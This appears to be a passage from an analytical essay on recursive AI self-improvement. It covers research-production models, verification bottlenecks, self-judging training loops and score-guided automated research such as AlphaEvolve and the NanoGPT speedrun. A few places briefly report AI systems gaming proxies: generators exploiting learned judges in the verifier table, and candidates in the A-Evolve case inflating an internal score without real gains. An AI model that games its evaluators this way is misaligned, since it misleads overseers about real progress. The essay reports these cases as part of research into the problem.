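The row for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, with experiments in place of checking. The last three rows give fairly similar results for a tenfold increase in labour but very different results for a thousandfold increase, so it will be hard to tell which row is right using data from the early years of AI assistance.

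This function has no separate term for checking. Most checking falls inside K, because developers check ideas by running experiments. If one proposed change in 20 works and each test uses one unit of computing power, a laboratory uses 20 units for every improvement it finds. If its researchers have better taste and one proposal in five works, it uses five. An AI system that proposes ten times as many changes at the original success rate needs ten times the computing power to test them. The laboratory would experience this as a shortage of chips, although better judgment would relieve it. Whitfill and Wu describe the dispute over σ in these terms. One view is that more thinking can replace experiments through better design and selection, and the other is that ideas eventually need a test that uses a lot of computing power.

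φ also reflects some of the cost of checking. Once researchers have found the large improvements, they have to look for smaller ones, and distinguishing an effect half as large from chance variation between runs takes four times as many runs. An economist who saw each advance costing more would conclude that ideas had become harder to find, even if much of the extra money was spent on confirming them. This complicates estimates such as that of the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

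### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They measured how much more computing power companies bought per employee as it became much cheaper relative to researchers. A 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in computing power per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

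This version of the model assumes that the computing power research needs does not depend on how large the leading models are. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, which replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. That number is

x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. Although chips became cheaper, the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. This version gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional labour is useless without additional experiments.

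The two estimates imply different conditions for an explosion when computing power is fixed and AI can do all the work of human researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which earlier estimates of returns to research do not rule out. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

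The estimate near zero deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

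The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating the price of computing power differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across these tests, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between their two conditions, by only about one standard error.

The choice between the two versions depends on how x changes, which is a verification question. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, so that x grew as fast as the largest models, the computing power needed for an experiment would stop rising and the first version would be correct. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant. Small experiments sometimes fail to predict large runs, so x cannot be raised arbitrarily, but a system with better research taste could plausibly raise it. Even if σ is below 1, the limit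 could still be far away. In the table, the limit for σ = 0.5 is five times the original effort because computing power has a weight of 0.2. With a weight of 0.02, the limit would be fifty times the original effort.

### How strong the loop has to be

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* studies the self-improvement loop rather than the inputs to research. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the cycles of the loop shrink quickly enough that their lengths add up to a finite time while their gains add up to infinity. The model has no separate term for checking, but any delay it causes is part of the length of a cycle.

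Suppose the first check takes six months. If each later check is 10 percent shorter, all the checks together take five years, so they do not prevent infinite growth. If the nth check instead takes six months divided by n, the total has no limit and infinite growth is impossible, but the first hundred checks would still take only about 2.6 years. Whether the total is finite is therefore a poor guide to how fast takeoff would be in practice. The length of the shortest possible check is a much better guide. If capability doubles every cycle, a minimum of one week allows 52 doublings a year, compared with two for a minimum of six months.

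Ord notes that improvement cycles vary widely in length. Replacing the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. But a system that keeps rewriting the software around an unchanged model will probably run out of improvements quickly. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI replaces human work, settle into a fast exponential when cycles can't get any shorter, and then level off.

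Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stayed constant. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

1. the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort;
2. the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more AI capability;
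3. the percentage gain in capability from 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency.

They set the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and treat one point as one unit of capability on a logarithmic scale. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is then about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by about 15 percent (1/6.5 is 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

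To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI assistance made them four times as productive. They spread this uplift over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9 percent per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, below the required 1. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. They also point out that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity, because labour is only one input. If experiments matter as much as labour, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and the strength falls to 0.28.

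Naam's estimate that the loop must be five to ten times stronger corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, if his ratio measures the same thing. Even below 1, a loop of strength k makes long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency 1/(1−k) times what it would be without feedback, provided training compute is constant and the other relationships stay fixed. Growth is 2.3 times as fast at 0.56, but only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast at Naam's values. He gives a single figure for the whole loop, so the effect of slow checking can't be separated from that of other weaknesses. Elsewhere he does give checking a large role, since he expects narrow superintelligence in fields where machines can verify their own results without waiting for people or the physical world.

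In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, checking is part of how research effort responds to capability, so a measurement of that response would include the effect of checking without a separate model of it. But the measurement would describe only the present. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise as models improve, while Amdahl's law implies that it falls if checking doesn't keep up.

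They show how such a fall could happen with two kinds of algorithm whose computing requirements add up. If each uses half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times more efficient, and further improvements to that one can never take the total past 2. Acceleration would then be temporary. Reasoning from first principles, they expect AI to help most where verification takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as in designing new architectures. Gains in the easily verified work may also be limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

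*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks low-hanging fruit. The comparison is about diminishing returns and leaves out checking, because anyone can see whether the robot has picked an apple.

None of this shows that the loop is weak. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists who made the calculation, call it "very loose" in METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out money, which their fuller model includes. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys processors for more experiments, so a bottleneck in experimental checking would gradually ease. They expect this effect to be slower than feedback through algorithms.

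*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a reproduction number, similar to Yudkowsky's k, that compares the strength of self-improvement feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Burtsev finds that a system can cross the threshold of 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid in a system that has not crossed it. Checking would affect two quantities that Burtsev proposes to measure, how long a development cycle takes and how effectively improvements carry over into successors, though it is not a separate quantity in the model.

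### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra of METR reasons in the other direction, from observed progress to what it implies about researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) starts from the finding that capabilities at Anthropic have recently improved about twice as fast as before, assumes that AI is responsible, and then makes four further assumptions.

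1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and AI has sped up only the software. If the two used to contribute equally, software progress must triple for the total to double. If software contributed two thirds, it must go 2.5 times faster. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the doubling are uncertain.
2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments in a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1).
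3. Labour and experiments have equal weight in that function, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra puts the necessary uplift of researchers at roughly tenfold.

She means that it is as if each researcher did everything ten times faster, which is more valuable than having ten times as many researchers, because people who work in parallel duplicate work and wait for one another. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because Cunningham and colleagues already doubted the earlier fourfold figure. Thomas Kwa is more cautious in a note listed in METR's *Notes*. From Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times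 as much code per day, he infers that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Cotra's experiment input includes checking by experiment, and her labour input includes checking by people, but neither kind of checking is modelled separately. Her result depends heavily on the weight she gives to each input. If labour had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster would take only 2.4 to 3.9 times the labour. If σ were 0.5 and the weights equal, no amount of labour could make progress more than twice as fast. So if AI labour caused the doubling, the doubling is evidence against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of σ, unless computing power for experiments also grew faster or AI learned to get more out of each experiment.

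Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her figures do not show that it will compound. With her weights, raising researchers' uplift from fourfold to tenfold multiplies research effort by 1.6. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, that increase would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration only if it came from a gain of about three ECI points or fewer.

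A tenfold uplift would also limit how much of a bottleneck human judgment can be. By Amdahl's law, researchers can work ten times faster overall only if the tasks that AI does not speed up used to take at most a tenth of their time. A tenfold uplift would therefore mean that either AI already speeds up much of the judging or judging never took much of their time. But Cotra inferred the tenfold uplift from assumed weights. If the uplift were 3.9, judgment that AI does not speed up could have taken up to 26 percent of a researcher's time, and if it were 2.4, up to 42 percent.

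## Training experiments in which models judge their own outputs

A language model can act as its own verifier during training. It answers a question many times, scores each answer, and trains on the ones it scored highest. Experiments with this method test the error form of the argument at small scale, because nobody outside the loop tells the model which answers are right.

### What a model gains from its own judgment

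Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the judging step contributes. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers, such as the share that are correct. A verifier g gives each answer a score û, and a rule w turns the score into a weight. In most of the experiments, w keeps answers above a threshold and drops the rest. The generation–verification gap is the gain in quality from this reweighting:

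gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

When a model judges its own outputs, the generator f and the verifier g are the same model. If 60 percent of all its answers are correct, and 70 percent of the answers it keeps after scoring are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. If its scores are unrelated to correctness, the gap is zero. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement, so if accuracy on a question rises from 60 to 70 percent, the relative gap is 10/40, or 25 percent.

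The gap excludes the effect of the training that follows, because training can raise a score for reasons other than self-improvement. After one round, two of the models improved by more than their gap because they had also learned to write answers in the required format. Comparing scores before and after training would have counted the formatting gain as self-improvement.

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had up to 72 billion parameters and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model gave 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers, although they could solve some of the problems. For models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used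 in pre-training, and each tenfold increase seemed to add about the same amount.

The absolute gains were small. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three ways of judging each gained between 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.65 points. The methods made partly different mistakes, so combining them helped.

Song and colleagues also paired different generators and verifiers, which bears on premise 3. A stronger verifier produced a larger gap, but a stronger generator produced a smaller one because its mistakes were harder to spot. Using a small model to judge a large one did not always help. A fixed verifier therefore becomes less useful as the generator improves. When a model judges its own outputs, its generation and judging improve together, and the rising relative gap suggests that the judging kept up on mathematics problems.

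On 3,610 trivia questions, however, the gap stayed below 1 point at every model size, though the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent correctly. A model that has never learned a fact has little basis for recognising it. Sudoku is Wei's example of an easily checked task, but on four-by-four puzzles the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2 percent and gained nothing by checking its answers. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9 percent, and filtering its answers raised this to 26 percent. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen examples of people checking mathematics, but not sudoku, during pre-training. A task can therefore be easy to verify in Wei's sense and still be beyond a particular model's ability to verify. A few lines of code would check a sudoku perfectly, which is a good reason to give a model tools instead of relying on its own judgment.

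### Repeated rounds

An intelligence explosion requires continued gains. Song and colleagues ran the whole loop repeatedly on GSM8K, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. With a simpler method, in which the model only labelled answers correct or incorrect, the gap vanished after one round. No new information enters such a loop. Once a model has trained on the answers it rates highly, it rates most of its new answers highly too, so its ratings do little to separate better answers from worse ones.

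The gap closed at a similar rate in models of every size, so more capable models did not gain additional rounds of improvement. This is stronger evidence against compounding than the stalling itself.

These results come from old models that wrote short answers and judged each one only once. Later work has kept the basic account and added to it. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes the loop with two quantities. Solver uncertainty is how unsure the model is, on average, of its ordinary answers. Verifier uncertainty is how unsure it is of the answers it picks as the best of several, and training lowers it. In this description, the model moves towards its own selections and has nothing more to learn from them once its ordinary answers are just as good by its own standards. But those standards can be wrong,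 because a model can become certain of a false answer.

Newer models can still benefit from their own judgment. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Chen et al., 2026) gave a model questions without answers, tools or a stronger teacher, and the model improved at mathematics, science and coding by filtering its own solutions. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang et al., 2026) used no verifier. It trained a model on its own samples, drawn with settings that cut off improbable words, and the model wrote better code. This looks like an exception to premise 2, although cutting off improbable words is a crude way to select by the model's confidence. Nobody knows how far such gains can go.

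Another response to stalling is to train the verifier. Wu and Raghunathan propose this in *Self-Trained Verification* (2026), having observed that when a model revises its answers in a loop, the verifier's scores can keep rising after accuracy has stalled. Chen and colleagues think the most important open question in this line of work is whether training the verifier on the model's own output removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

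### Reinforced errors and lost variety

Training that rewards a model's confidence also rewards its confident mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the wrong answer 12 seven times and the right answer 15 three times. Rewarding the most common answer makes 12 even more common in the next round. Tan, Yuan and colleagues studied this problem in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025). Chen and colleagues report its finding that rewards tied to a model's confidence were systematically too high for mistakes made with high confidence, so training strengthened the errors the model was surest of. The training would have appeared to make steady progress if measured only by the model's agreement with itself.

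A self-improvement loop can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Song and colleagues tracked this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. After several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model scored higher when k was small and lower when k was large. It gave its usual correct answers more reliably but lost some that it had found only occasionally, possibly because it failed to judge them correct. For research, this loss matters more than the gain, because one unusual idea that works may be worth more than a hundred competent ones.

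Models' outputs can become less varied over generations even when no judgment is wrong. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and two co-authors, shows this for an idealised generator that copies the frequencies in a sample of its predecessor's outputs. If variety is measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, a generation that learns from N samples keeps on average a fraction 1 − 1/N of the previous generation's variety. With 100 samples per generation, half the variety is gone after 69 generations. Real training is more complicated, and keeping old data or adding new data changes the result.

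A trustworthy verifier doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), Jianzhe Lin trained models to write code, with a reward that depended on a reliable check of each program. According to Chen and colleagues, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Penalties meant to keep the model close to its earlier state did not prevent this. Since the check was sound, the failure was in optimisation rather than verification, and a perfect judge of individual answers would not have prevented it. A developer that tested saved versions of the model during training could at least return to the best one.

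### Adding an outside check

In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), Bentley DeVilling had models from three providers criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds. The paper reports that informational change per round fell by 55 percent, and that one verification step in the third round increased it again. The experiment used prompting rather than training, and a changed answer is not necessarily a better one.

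Zenil and his co-authors ran a cleaner comparison, though with a small program search instead of a language model. The search had to identify which of 11,250 simple rules had generated a sequence of zeros and ones, starting from eight known digits. Over 14 cycles, one version of the loop added digits that its current best rule predicted. Another received the true digit at a random position each cycle, and a third received it at the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most. The table shows the results for 48 target sequences.

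| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Targets whose rule the loop found | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own prediction | 54% | 2% | 14.7 |
| The truth, at a random position | 99% | 88% | 7.3 |
| The truth, where candidates disagreed most | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

The averages count a target that the loop never solved as 15 cycles. The closed loop's accuracy didn't get worse, but it stayed close to that of a coin toss. All three versions perfectly fitted the digits they had accepted, so internal consistency could not distinguish the loop that was learning nothing from the two that were solving the problem. True digits helped, as expected, but the more useful result is that choosing what to check cut the number of cycles by almost a third.

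### The verification hierarchy

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers in four levels, from most to least reliable. The examples from AI research in the last column are illustrative.

| Verifier | How it can fail | Possible use in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers | Someone wrote down the wrong statement to prove | Proving that a faster routine gives the same result |
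| Execution feedback, such as tests and benchmarks | A bad change passes | Timing training code, comparing test loss |
| Learned judges, such as AI reviewers | The judge lacks competence, or the generator learns to exploit it | Reviewing code and research proposals |
| The model's own confidence | The model is confidently wrong | Guessing which idea will work |

Verifiers lower in the list are less reliable but can handle a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues find that, in the papers they surveyed, systems with verifiers higher in the list showed stronger self-improvement. Program search with automatic evaluators has produced some of the best results, while models that criticize their own reasoning without outside help have often failed to correct it. Chen and colleagues call this link a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law".

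The evidence may be one-sided, as with the benchmarks behind Wei's law. Real gains are harder to demonstrate in areas without a good verifier, and Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer fields where checks are quick and need few resources. The hierarchy is still a sensible guide to how far to trust a loop's reported gains, but it is weaker evidence about how much progress is possible without strong verifiers. The collapse Lin reported also shows that a loop near the top of the hierarchy may not keep improving.

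### Zenil's argument and the reply to it

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Zenil used the weakness of closed loops to make a general argument against an intelligence explosion. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, if the share of a model's training signal that comes from outside shrinks towards zero, the model degenerates, losing variety and amplifying random errors.

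The later paper with co-authors gives a simple derivation of why imitation alone leads nowhere. Suppose a model produces outputs with distribution Q, and a successor R trains to predict them. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) measures the randomness in the outputs, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of its predecessor. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as a rule for choosing which outputs to learn from.

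Zenil and his co-authors now consider the original condition on outside information too strong. In their revised model, each generation mixes a share of outside data with the previous generation's outputs. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the initial discrepancy from the outside data remains after 99 generations, even though outside data by then makes up only a hundredth of the mixture. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the discrepancy never falls below half its initial size. The share in any one generation can therefore become tiny, provided the cumulative correction is large enough. In this model, however, complete success means matching the outside data, so even the first set of shares never produces a system that surpasses that data.

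One reply to Zenil's argument is that AI research is not a closed loop. Chen and colleagues say that no practical system has to run one, and the revised paper says the same. A chess program can generate all its own training games, but the rules still determine who wins. A model that rewrites code and times it gets a measurement it does not control. Neither needs a person to correct it. On this reading, Zenil's argument rules out an explosion driven by models imitating themselves, which is not how AI companies improve their models, but leaves open one driven by automated experiments. Nobody has established how much outside correction is enough.

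A second AI model may also be less independent of the first than it appears. Zenil and his co-authors had 26 language models predict simple digit sequences, then examined the part of each model's predictions that no mixture of the possible rules could explain. These deviations were more alike within a model family (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). The finding is exploratory and concerns an artificial task, but it gives developers some reason to choose a judge from a different family than the generator.

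### When the verifier can run experiments

In the experiments of Song and colleagues, improvement stalled after two or three rounds, with each round reusing what the model already knew. This is a poor forecast for research loops, because their training runs produce new measurements. Research loops are more likely to be limited by how many experiments developers can run and how much they learn from each one.

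Outside measurements can expose a faulty proxy metric. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), Shi, He and colleagues let an AI system manage the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement. According to Chen and colleagues, the system detected that candidates were setting records on its internal development score without improving on the external target, a comparison it could not have made with the internal score alone. It then began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate.

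Experiments correct only the judgments that a developer tests, though. If an AI system uses its own confidence to decide which ideas get a training run, the results will show which favoured ideas fail, but not which rejected ideas would have worked. The loop could then lose good but unusual ideas, just as the Qwen model lost its rare correct answers, even if every experiment it ran was sound. Using some computing power to test ideas in which the system has low confidence would reveal these mistakes, but more runs would fail.

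## Automated AI research guided by a score

The best reply to the verification argument is that machine learning is an experimental field. A developer doesn't need an expert to assess its data-ordering rule if a comparison run shows whether the loss falls, training finishes sooner or the benchmark score rises. If those measurements are reliable, the idea can come from anywhere, even from a system with no research taste that proposes changes almost at random. Anthropic leans toward this view when it describes large-scale research progress as mostly a function of the tools and resources that determine how many experiments people can run and how soon they get results. Wei's verifier's law also supports this reply.

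The reply is that a self-improvement loop does need a verifier, but AI research already has one that works without understanding the work it evaluates. For example, a stopwatch times a superhuman engineer's code as accurately as a student's. It then seems easy to meet Premise 3, which requires the verifier to stay reliable as the candidates become more capable than it is.

### How experiments replace judgment

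An ablation tests one component of a training recipe by removing it and keeping everything else the same. If a recipe contains five tricks, five more runs, each missing a different trick, show which ones contribute, even if nobody knows why. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that pruned a recipe this way and shortened training by about 20 steps, because some components they had added were harmful. But an ablation tests a component only in combination with the others. A recipe with 20 optional components has more than a million possible combinations, so researchers or AI agents still have to choose which ones to run.

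A scaling-law extrapolation predicts what a change will do in a model that is too large to train just for a test. The loss often falls smoothly as training compute C grows, roughly as

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b depend on the recipe. The developer trains several small models of increasing size with each recipe, fits the two curves and compares them at the size it cares about. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is 3 percent lower with the new recipe in the smallest model, but falls by 9 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, against 10 percent for the old recipe. The new recipe is then ahead until the runs are about 570 times the size of the smallest, and behind after that. A developer that compared only small models would pick the wrong one.

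A held-out test uses examples that played no part in training, so it exposes a model that has only memorised its data. The test becomes less reliable if a search consults it thousands of times, because the best of thousands of scores is partly due to luck on those particular examples. This matters a great deal for a training recipe that a developer wants to use on its next model, though Wei points out that it doesn't matter when the goal is to solve one open problem, because only that problem counts.

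### Evolving programs against an evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how far a search can get when it has a good score to guide it. In the procedure that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of the versions it has tried. In each round it picks one version to modify and others for inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. Gemini models propose edits, the user's function scores the edited program, and AlphaEvolve adds the new version to the database. A fast model proposes many of the edits, and a stronger one occasionally proposes better ones.

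On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method in this setting. Some of its other results feed back into AI development. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that AlphaEvolve sped up one routine in Gemini's architecture by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the figures for savings inside Google come only from the company.

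AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the faster training routine is a small case of recursive self-improvement. The routine's 23 percent speed-up cut total training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken up about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

The compute needed for this kind of search depends on how many candidates are checked and how long each check takes. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, used millions of samples from a language model, and needed a check that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend around 100 compute-hours on each candidate. A million checks of 20 minutes take about 330,000 hours, as do 3,300 checks of 100 hours. If all processor hours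 are equivalent, a better generator made it possible to test each candidate 300 times as long with the same total compute. More capable AI can therefore ease a verification bottleneck without a better verifier, because it wastes fewer checks.

Checking more ideas still takes more processor time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, notes that if each check has a fixed time budget, total processor time rises in direct proportion to the number of calls to the language model. AlphaEvolve reduces this time with a cascade, in which a candidate reaches the longer tests only after it has done well on the shorter ones.

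People supplied the scores. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes them spending many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that need manual experiments, and they let a language model grade qualities, such as simplicity, that are hard to put into a function. Judgment is still needed, but for building the evaluator instead of assessing each candidate. This is usually worthwhile because one evaluator can score thousands of candidates.

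### A coding agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that applies a similar search to itself. It keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces his proofs with benchmark tests. The system starts with one simple agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can execute commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The child then takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It can join even if it scores lower than its parent, because a mediocre agent sometimes leads to a good one several steps later.

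After 80 iterations, the score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Progress was slower in a control experiment where the original agent wrote all the modifications and improved agents wrote none. This is evidence that the gains fed back into the search, as an intelligence explosion requires. There was also less progress when each agent had to build on the latest version instead of drawing on the archive.

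The search could improve only the tools and working methods around the language model, because the model itself and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores better on coding problems is better at improving itself. This is reasonable, since changing one's own code is a coding task, but deciding which feature to add is a different skill from fixing a reported bug.

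Even these tests were too expensive to run in full on every agent, so each new agent first tried ten tasks, and only promising agents went on to more. An agent that can solve half of such tasks will typically score between about 35 and 65 percent on a sample of ten, which makes the sample too noisy to rank good agents, though it can still identify broken ones.

### Faster training code

Anthropic's own example is closer to the work of building a successor. Each time the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times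 speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

Similar loops have worked outside the large companies. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up a system called autoresearch, which sped up nanochat, his small open language-model project. METR (2026) lists this in an April note among anecdotes about autonomous contributions to AI research. People report successes more often than failures, so such anecdotes are a poor guide to how often the method works.

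The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a fuller record. Contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 processors in as little time as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The code is therefore already very good, unlike the starting code in Anthropic's task, so a further gain is more like a gain at the frontier.

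METR (2026) tested six models on it for a July report on what METR calls the expenditure horizon. Each agent had up to $10,000 and five days, with 32 H100 processors for experiments. The agents started from a record training run of about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup that a second measurement confirmed.

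The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement as the agent. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR estimates from interviews that a 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour, which gives horizons of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These horizons are uncertain because they depend heavily on the labour estimate. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1 percent improvement costs $1,000 of human labour, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

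Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. Two of the most prolific human contributors set 25 records between them and spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing, or about $300 per record. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." An agent that spent $7,000 on experiments for a gain worth one or two human contributions was using at least ten times as much computing power per contribution. METR blames part of this difference on its own set-up, which encouraged waste by giving agents constant access to the processors. Even so, the comparison fits fairly well with the reply that experiments can replace human judgment, though the agents needed a lot of them to do it.

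### Better scores and new methods

METR sorted the first 77 speedrun records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas 3 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total speed-up of 31 times. So a search that only applies and tunes what others have discovered can achieve a lot, which supports Anthropic's view that most progress is incremental, but it depends on others to keep making discoveries. One of the first 20 records came from an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones.

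Agents have been much weaker at finding new methods. In spring 2026 Prime Intellect, an AI company, let Codex and Claude Code work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 H200 hours, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They were good at sweeping settings and combining published methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

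Part of the explanation is that the agents didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate when they tried a new optimiser, so they dropped some directions that may have deserved more time. Relying on a score makes this mistake tempting, because the existing recipe has had months of tuning and a better method will often score worse at first. Someone has to judge whether the idea is promising enough to keep working on until it has had a fair test.

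AlphaEvolve discovered its matrix algorithm by optimizing a score, so the two kinds of progress overlap. But counting multiplications needs no tuning, and a correct program that uses 48 is better than one that uses 49 as soon as it exists.

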